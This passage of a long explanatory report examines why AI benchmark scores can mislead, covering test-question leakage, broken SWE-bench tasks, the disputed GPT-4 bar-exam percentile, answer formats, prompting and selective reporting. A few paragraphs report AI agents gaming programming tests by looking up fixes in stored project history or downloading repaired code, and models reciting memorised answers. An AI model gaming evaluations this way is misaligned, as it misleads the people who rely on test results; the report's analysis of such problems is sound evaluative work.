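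Even so, METR's conclusion is open to considerable doubt. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When it included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's tests are also becoming saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them, and METR is uncertain how closely the scores reflect wider real-world ability.

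A company may have reason to hide successes as well as failures, so readers who discount its announced successes to account for hidden failures should also allow for hidden successes. It is hard to judge how large either correction should be without outside access, which companies are free to refuse. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

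## Do high scores survive fresh questions?

Outsiders can investigate contamination more easily than a company's unpublished results, because anyone can write new questions and test a released model on them. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones and the model does much worse on them, its old score was probably inflated because the old questions were in its training data. Researchers have made this comparison several times since 2019. Some scores fell by more than ten points and others barely changed, and contamination did not always cause the drop.

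### How test questions reach a model

Researchers publish most benchmarks on the web, where developers also gather training data, so test questions can end up in that data. Searching it for passages that match the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exams, does not catch every leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, cites earlier research on two kinds of material that such a search misses: paraphrased questions, and datasets derived from a benchmark without repeating any question exactly. *Soft Contamination* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies the first kind, training questions that mean the same as test questions.

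The developers of Soofi S, an open German language model, accidentally caused a leak of this kind. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* explains that they wanted the model to learn the formats of 25 standard benchmarks, so they trained it on reworded practice questions. Their software found the practice questions by looking for the label "train". But the science benchmark GPQA has no practice questions, and the site that hosts it labels the test itself "train", so reworded test questions went into the training data in both English and German. An audit found three more benchmarks with the same labelling problem, though the developers had not used those to evaluate the model.

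A model with web access can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of severity. In the mildest, search results reveal the benchmark's name or the question's identifier. In the second, the model finds material about the question itself, and in the worst, it finds the question with its answer and can copy it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found a similar weakness in programming tests, where AI agents could look up the correct fix in a software project's stored history or download the repaired code. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS hid the history and blocked the download site, but more capable models may find other ways to cheat.

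### How much a leak can add

Suppose a model would answer a fraction *s* of unseen questions and a fraction *r* of leaked questions correctly, and a fraction *f* of the test has leaked. Its score is (1 − *f*)*s* + *fr*, so the leak adds *f*(*r* − *s*).

If 200 of the 1,000 questions on a test have leaked, a model that gets 60% of unseen questions and 95% of leaked ones right will answer 480 + 190 = 670 correctly. That is 67%, seven points above its accuracy on unseen questions. Another model that has seen none of the questions and scores 64% is better but ranks lower.

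The same leak raises a strong model's score much less. If the model can already answer 92% of unseen questions, recalling all 200 leaked answers adds only 1.6 points. But a very high score does not by itself show that a model is strong, since a weak model could also reach 95% if the whole test had leaked.

### How researchers look for leaks

One method is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor did this informally when they found that GPT-4 solved old programming problems but not new ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records when each problem was released so that testers can make the comparison routinely. Scores can also drop after the cutoff because the newer problems are harder, and a model that can search the web may find answers to problems released after its cutoff.

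Another method is to give the model the beginning of a question and ask for the rest. The Decoder reports that researchers tried this on Qwen2.5, an older family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the missing part 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. Its performance fell sharply on problems it could not have seen in training. Reconstructing a question is strong evidence that it was in the training data, because few people could guess the exact end of a word problem. Failing to do so is weaker evidence that the question was absent, since a model can learn how to solve a problem without learning its wording.

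Researchers can also check whether a model does better on questions that resemble its training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared the most and least similar questions on two programming benchmarks and found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because the kinds of problem that appear often in training data are also easier.

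A model that has memorised a benchmark's official answers should also repeat the mistakes in them. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU. Of the 69 disputed questions they examined, 63 had a wrong official answer. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases, so on those questions, at least, the models were not reciting the official answers. But if they had repeated a wrong official answer on another question, they would have appeared to agree with the benchmark, and the question might never have been disputed.

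The most direct way to check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Two experiments that did this, one with pictures and one with school mathematics, had quite different results.

### New pictures for old image classifiers

By 2019, researchers had competed on ImageNet for almost a decade, repeatedly using the same public pictures to choose between designs. Many suspected that they had fitted their models to those particular pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a second test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website as the original set and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran more than 60 models on both sets.

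Every model did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain such a large fall, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is only about one point. The remaining explanations were that researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures or that the new pictures were harder.

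Across a decade of models, the later ones lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than the earlier ones. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because researchers had spent longer fitting them to it. Recht and his colleagues found that new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. They concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as well as they had on the original test.

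A drop on fresh questions therefore does not prove contamination. Absolute scores also look fragile, because a small difference in how workers filtered photographs lowered the models' accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years. Recht and colleagues point out that claims of human-level performance depended on such scores. Their result does not rule out contamination in today's language models, however. The image researchers had trained their models on a separate, known set of pictures and had only tuned them to the test, whereas a language model may have trained on the test itself.

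### New school mathematics problems

The closest equivalent for language models is a study of GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a private test of 1,205 new problems that the company Scale AI had people write without help from AI.

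The team was able to test more thoroughly than the ImageNet researchers whether the two tests were equally hard. They matched the tests on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. They also showed people sets of five problems and offered a reward for picking out the new one. People picked correctly 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new test may have been slightly easier.

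Between April and July 2024, the team ran many models on both tests. The largest drop in accuracy on the new problems was 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while leading models, including those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, lost little or none. The affected models could still solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

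Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models did about as well on fresh questions. Their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without having memorised them. The team leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company was unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

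Leakage also explained only part of the drops. The team measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k questions, since a model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned it a fairly low probability. The published training data for the Llemma models includes a few of the test questions, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers can raise a score without a leak, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version does best on the benchmark.

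For a model that gets about 80% right, the difference between two tests of roughly 1,200 questions has a margin of error of about three points, so a small drop in one model means little. The consistent drops across whole families of models are better evidence. The leading models' good result shows that they could do school mathematics in 2024, but it is weak evidence that their scores on harder tests were free of leakage. The best already scored above 95% on GSM8k, and if they could do equally well on new problems, a leak could have added no more than about five points. On a harder test, memorised answers could raise a score by more.

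### A programming benchmark and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified was one of those harder tests. It gives a model a real request to fix or change an open-source program, then runs automated tests on the code the model writes. Code that passes may still not be good enough to use. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in August 2024, after software engineers had removed faulty tasks from an earlier version, and AI developers soon quoted scores on it at almost every major launch.

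In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one task required a function with a particular name, so a model could fix the bug and still fail because it chose another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the instructions.

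OpenAI examined only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were all impossible and the rest were sound, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which someone could have mistaken for a slowdown in AI.

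But the audit also found leakage, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. If memory explains all 31 successes, those tasks alone added about six points to the model's overall score.

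To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns per task, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its solution from the task's identifier alone. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many each had seen or how much this raised its score. OpenAI didn't estimate either.

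OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The same check had found less leakage in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the recommendation did not last. The next day, a programmer posted on the forum LessWrong *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It found that in many tasks the automated tests barely checked the feature the model had to write. One set of tests required a wrong answer, because the benchmark's makers had copied the tests from a project before someone corrected the mistake.

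In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 27.4% broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The 80.3% score is suspiciously high for a test with so many faults. If the engineers' count is right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The model must have passed most of the other broken tasks by satisfying a requirement that the instructions left out or got wrong. It could have guessed the requirement, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered the answer. Ganhotra reports that by April 2026 OpenAI was adding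 a note to its SWE-bench Pro score that mentioned "evidence of memorization". He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, and he complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without saying which tasks it had judged faulty.

Some other testers now use different programming tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 in its index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The faults make it hard to say how much of the 57-point rise came from better programming, though they don't mean that AI made no progress.

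Faults in a test can also make a model look much less capable than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked the questions, official solutions and model answers on six physics benchmarks. When they reviewed answers that had been marked wrong, they traced most of them to faults in the benchmark or its grading. After corrections, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another benchmark. The corrected scores exclude questions the physicists could not repair, so the original and corrected scores don't come from identical tests. Still, leakage would have to raise scores by a very large amount to offset an error of 31 points.

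### Rankings can outlast scores

The ImageNet experiment suggests that a benchmark can mismeasure how good each model is but still rank the models correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases his general account of benchmarks on this distinction. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) also quotes. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test sets away. They instead put them online and reused them thousands of times, but the field still advanced.

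Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tended to do well on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking held on many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

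Hardt does not think this protection extends to language models. The image models were all trained on the same data, but nobody outside a company knows what its language model was trained on. One model may have been trained more for a test than another, which can reverse their order, as with the models that scored 67% and 64%. Developers now also combine many tests into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, where a losing candidate can affect who wins, and notes that adding weak models to some popular combined benchmarks changes the order at the top.

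His remedy for unequal practice is to train every model a little further on the same relevant material before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested a version that needs no separate practice material. When the researchers tested models directly, two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MathQA, ranked them quite differently, but the rankings agreed much better after every model had adapted to the task.

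This is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts comparisons, but outsiders can use the method only on models they can train further. It also measures what a model could do after practice, whereas a customer may care more about how the model on sale performs.

Most capability milestones are claims that a machine has reached a certain level, such as passing an exam or matching human experts. Even a perfect ranking of models cannot establish that. Hardt agrees with critics that test scores are especially misleading when people use them to compare machines with humans. His argument is far more useful for choosing between two models than for judging what AI can do from one score.

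### Measuring the leakage in a present-day score

The best evidence would start with a private version of the benchmark, matched to the original but written after the model's training ended. Testers would run both versions with the same prompts and tools and without web access. To allow for any difference in difficulty, they would also test a model of similar strength that could not have seen the old questions. Suppose the first model falls from 80% on the old version to 70% on the new one, while the comparison model falls from 78% to 75%. Greater difficulty seems to account for about 3 points, so roughly 7 of the first model's 10 lost points need another explanation, such as leakage or heavy practice on similar questions.

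A suitable clean model is hard to find because any model strong enough to compare with today's best is recent and has probably trained on the same web pages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B as clean models because their training data predated GSM8k. But both models were weak, and a model that solves few problems on either test gives little evidence about which test is harder.

The fresh version of a test must also be large. With only 100 questions in each version, the scores of a model that gets about 80% right could differ by 11 points through chance alone. The fresh version must stay secret too, which is difficult because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. Zhang's team held back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked this way.

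Developers could provide stronger evidence because they have the training data. They could publish results for each question and mark the questions that appear in the data, even as paraphrases. Better still, they could train two copies of a small model, one with the test material in its data and one without, and compare their scores. This would separate leakage from general skill more clearly than any outside test, though a large model might memorise more than a small one.

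Testers can also set problems that nobody has solved. Levent Alpöge and Claude can't have copied their November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a leaked answer, because nobody had proved it before. Such problems can't replace a twin test, since nobody knows in advance how hard they are and a few solutions are too few to give a score. But solving one can show that a model can go beyond what it has read, which a high score on an old public benchmark can't show by itself.

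## How question format and comparison group change a result

A test can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions before. OpenAI found none of the bar exam questions in GPT-4's training data, and the long dispute over GPT-4's score has been about which people OpenAI compared the model with and how the researchers graded its essays.

### Where the "top 10%" came from

States that use the Uniform Bar Exam score it out of 400. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, the six essays are worth 120, and two longer tasks, in which the candidate drafts a legal document from supplied materials, are worth 80. Katz and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the drafting tasks, a total of 297. OpenAI reported 298. Nearly all of these states set the pass mark at 270 or lower, so GPT-4 passed comfortably.

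The percentile began in a footnote to the researchers' March 2023 draft, where they wrote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers" on a chart "generally available online". OpenAI wrote "around the top 10%" in its launch text and gave no source. Illinois Tech's press release reported that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the bar exam, "good enough to place in the 90th percentile", but 75% was the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice half alone.

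*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a 2024 paper by Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, traces the 90th-percentile figure to its likely origin. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. The best-known charts online come from Illinois, which released them for its own, similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. On the latest July chart, the same score is at the 70th percentile, and GPT-4's score is at about the 68th.

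The two charts differ because different people take the exam in February. Most candidates take it in July, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. In February 2023, 62% of first-time candidates passed, compared with 35% of repeaters. The gap between the sittings persisted in 2026. On the multiple-choice half, NCBE reported a national average of 131.2 out of 200 for February, and NCBE (2026) reported 140.7 for July.

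### How Martínez re-estimated the score

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, and they score 16 points lower than first-timers on multiple choice. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers only. No chart exists for them, so he built one by assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

First-timers averaged 143.8 on multiple choice. Examiners scale the written half to match the multiple-choice half, so he used 143.8 for that too, which gives an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. To find the spread of scores he used New York's pass rate. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the average and *z* the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of candidates who fail, then the standard deviation is

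σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

The published percentiles correspond to a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which is the 62nd percentile of a normal distribution. On the written half, GPT-4 scored 140, slightly below the average and at the 42nd percentile.

Nearly all practising lawyers have passed the exam, so to compare GPT-4 with lawyers he removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-time takers. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time takers. Subtracting the 31% who were removed leaves 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. His results table gives the 45th percentile, but the paper's abstract gives the 48th. Another of his tables puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile, which may explain the mismatch.

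| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

The last row is the least reliable. To rank GPT-4 on each half of the exam, Martínez assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on that half had failed the whole exam, and removed them. He concedes that this assumption is implausible, because a strong score on one half can make up for a weak one on the other.

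Which row to quote depends on the claim. February candidates are real test takers, so "the top 10% of test takers" was not false, but few readers would have guessed that most of the comparison group had already failed the exam. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with first-timers, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with a lawyer. He also points out that candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark. GPT-4's percentile, whether the 90th or the 45th, therefore means less than the same percentile would on the law school admission test, where every point helps.

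GPT-4 still improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, so the gain was about 60 percentile points, rather than the 80 that OpenAI's figures implied.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the re-estimate when a draft of it appeared. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that they stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection about who sits the February exam. The second is also a weak argument against the estimate for first-timers, because Martínez took the first-timers' average from a 2022 publication, which probably already reflected any harm from the pandemic. Both sides agree that converting the score is difficult without official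 data. OpenAI declined to comment on the published paper, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024).

The original number still appears in some places despite the correction. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, ranks GPT-4 first with "a score of 0.900" but lists no other models. It presents a disputed percentile as an exam score.

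### How the researchers graded the essays

Martínez confirmed the multiple-choice result. He ran GPT-4 on the questions 50 times and it averaged 75.6%, compared with the 75.7% that Katz and his colleagues had reported. He could not check the written half the same way because essays have no answer key.

Two of the study's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, graded GPT-4's essays by agreeing on a mark for each one. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" published by the state of Maryland, whereas bar examiners use a detailed marking guide for each question. The marks those Maryland answers received are unknown. Examiners also train first, practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree, and don't know whose work they are grading. The two authors knew they were grading GPT-4, but they later gave samples to other lawyers without telling them GPT-4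 had written them, and those lawyers' marks were as high or higher.

Katz and colleagues say they gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately because it answered in more detail that way, while a human candidate sees all the parts together. They also seem to have converted marks into points by simple proportion. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, and 4.2/6 of 200 is 140. Real examiners adjust essay marks to the spread of multiple-choice scores, which could have given a different number.

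Small errors in GPT-4's essay marks could change its percentile substantially without affecting whether it passed. At a pass mark of 270, it had 27 points to spare, so its average essay mark could have fallen from 4.2 to 3.4 and it would still have passed. But Martínez calculates that if its written score was 9 points too high, or about a quarter of a mark on the six-point essay scale, its essays belong at the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers, not the 42nd.

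Law graders often disagree by more than that. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German practice exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Marks also rise with an essay's length and its use of legal jargon, both of which a language model can easily produce.

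### What multiple choice gives away

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so a candidate can find it by ruling out the others. Katz and his colleagues measured this by asking the models to rank the options. ChatGPT, in the version they tested, put the right answer first on 46.3% of criminal law questions and first or second on 77.8%. So it could often rule out two options without identifying which of the other two was correct. Doing that would earn no credit on an essay question and would not satisfy a client.

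Guessing also raises scores. A candidate who knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest blindly among *n* options scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n* on average. Someone who knows half the answers therefore gets 62.5% with four options but only 53% with sixteen. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, includes both four-option and sixteen-option questions. GPT-5 scored 62.7% with four options, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% with sixteen. Assuming blind guessing, the formula gives almost the same *k* for both, 50% and 49%. The comparison is rough because the models differ and seldom guess blindly, but it shows that the number of options alone can produce a ten-point gap.

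In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025, Bedi and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. A model that had worked out the right treatment should choose the new option because that treatment was no longer listed, while a model that picks whatever looks most familiar would choose a wrong treatment.

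All six models did worse on the altered questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered 26 fewer of the 68 questions correctly, a drop of 38 percentage points. The two models built to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops, 16 points for o3-mini and 9 for DeepSeek-R1. The 9-point drop is only six questions and could partly be chance.

The models may have relied on recognising a familiar answer, but "none of the others" is also an awkward answer for anyone to choose. A candidate must confidently reject every other option, whereas normally it is enough to find one that fits well. Exam writers seldom make "none of the others" the right answer, so a test-wise candidate may distrust it. Human scores on both versions would be needed to separate a weakness of AI from the difficulty of the question. The study is better evidence that the original scores overstated how securely the models knew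 the medicine, since a patient who describes symptoms offers no list of options. It is weak evidence about current models, because all six models tested date from early 2025 or before.

### Written answers

If answer choices help a model more than they help people, the model should rank lower against people on written questions. GPT-4 did rank lower on the written half of the bar exam, at the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers, compared with the 79th on multiple choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, describes the same pattern in earlier research from several countries, including Brazil, where models did surprisingly well on multiple choice but struggled with open-ended tasks.

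*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) shows how one model's results can differ by question format. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top human scores on each of four Indian law exams with objective questions, by 7.6 to 25.3 marks. Five graders also marked written answers from the model and from a person for a paper on court practice and procedure, part of the exam for advocates-on-record, the lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. All five gave the person higher marks, but their margins ranged from half a mark to 30 marks, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

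These comparisons can't isolate the effect of format, because a written exam paper usually tests other skills as well. A cleaner experiment would give a model the same legal question with and without answer options, and do the same with people. The hard part would be finding a grading rule that works for both formats.

The rule for scoring a task can largely determine the result. *Legal Agent Benchmark initial results*, from Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, counts a task as passed only if the work meets every requirement on an expert's list. Under that rule, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. Suppose a task has 25 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently. It will meet all of them 0.9²⁵ of the time, or 7.2%. A newspaper could truthfully report that this hypothetical model gets 90% of legal work right or that it fails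 93% of legal tasks. The strict rule makes sense when one missed deadline can ruin a case, but the share of requirements met is more useful for judging a first draft that a lawyer will correct.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on how testers run it, even when the questions, grading and comparison group stay the same. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he told it that it was taking the bar exam, specified the layout of the reply and included worked examples. That difference moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile on multiple choice among people who had passed the exam. The published result used prompts between these extremes, so it understated what GPT-4 could do on the multiple-choice half with better instructions.

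By late 2025, prompt wording mattered less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test is short enough that chance could account for the whole range.

Tests of agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with tools, leave far more choices to the tester. Epoch AI found that the choice of software around the model matters most for weaker models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a test of simulated customer service depending on whether testers connected to the model through MiniMax's own interface or the standard one. Some tests use a second AI model to play the customer or grade the answer, and changing that model can also change the result. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks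 in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3. Leaving out 23 tasks can raise or lower a score by a few points, depending on how hard they were.

Epoch AI accepts that there is no single correct way to set up a test. Using the same setup for every model is best for ranking them. To find out what AI can do at its best, testers should use each company's leading product, though the comparison is then no longer fair.

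Allowing more attempts can raise a score without any change in the model. Suppose a model always solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and has a 30% chance of solving each of the remaining 20. With one attempt per task, it will score 46% on average. If a tester allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the chance of solving each uncertain task rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and the average score rises to about 57%. The higher score is a fair measure for a programmer who can run automated tests and keep whichever attempt works, but it overstates the model's usefulness to someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones. Katz and his colleagues averaged several runs of the multiple-choice exam, which is the right method for comparing the model with people who sit it once.

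### Do these effects shrink in newer models?

Differences in setup are no smaller in tests of AI agents. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the results tables that four companies published when they released major models within a week in early September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models on nominally the same benchmark. Marie suspects that the benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring differed. Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables, although Meta's figure was nearly double Anthropic's for Opus 5 and more than double for GPT-5.6 Sol.

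Newer models score so high on multiple-choice law questions that a favourable format can add little. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports a test on 200 practice questions, apparently the same set that Katz and his colleagues used. ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5% right, Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%, compared with 75.7% for GPT-4 three years earlier and 68% for the average student. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, which it says answered every question correctly, so it had no motive to overstate the other three models' scores. But it acknowledges that any of the models may have seen the questions in training. The exam is also being replaced, and ten jurisdictions switched to a redesigned version in July 2026.

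The best models have improved enormously at written answers. Law professors at the University of Maryland have been giving OpenAI's models their own final exams and grading the answers on the same curve as their students', which avoids the problem of the February candidates. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades between B+ and D, while o3, three semesters later, earned three A+s. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5's grades ranged from A+ down to B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes the professors' view that this was "far short of superhuman" and perhaps no better than o3. But a curve that stops at A+ can't measure improvement beyond the best student, and with eight exams, one lenient or severe grader could explain the difference between the two years.

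In a Stanford study that compared AI with teachers, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then judged answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). Graders' taste for long and fluent answers may have helped the AI. But that taste can't easily explain why the professors flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than human ones, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

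Most models score far below this level. *GPBam* (2026), published in November, tested 32 models on 81 cases in German public law, each of which required a full written opinion. Without access to legal sources, Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67. The third-best model scored 44, and the median was 30. A reader who hears that "AI" can now write a legal opinion therefore needs to know which model was tested. This matters less with multiple-choice questions, where the three general models in Descrybe's test scored within five points of each other.

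The choice of comparison group can change a model's percentile a lot, but it makes little difference once the model outscores nearly everyone. In Martínez's tables, a bar exam score of 300 is at the 90th percentile of February candidates but the 48th percentile of those who passed. A score of 360 is at the 99th and 97th percentiles of the same two groups.

When models score in the middle of the range, the choice of comparison still affects the conclusion. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight leading models on essay questions from the Thai bar exam, marked out of 30 with a pass mark of 15. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20, close to the best of 42 students, and the weakest model scored 8. The paper counts two passes among the eight models (25%) and 15 among the 42 students (36%). It notes that one could say either that the models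 match the median student or that they pass less often than people do. The second statement may not hold, because the paper also gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 16, which would make three passes out of eight (37.5%) and put the models slightly ahead.

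## Which results are reported and which are left out

A developer can mislead readers by publishing only the results that turned out well, even if the questions are fresh, the grading is fair and the comparison group is sensible. How misleading this is depends on how many results the developer kept back, which outsiders can seldom count directly. They have come closest to a count for the benchmarks that companies name at a launch, the model versions that companies test on a public leaderboard, and the unsolved mathematics problems given to AI.

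### The benchmarks in a launch announcement

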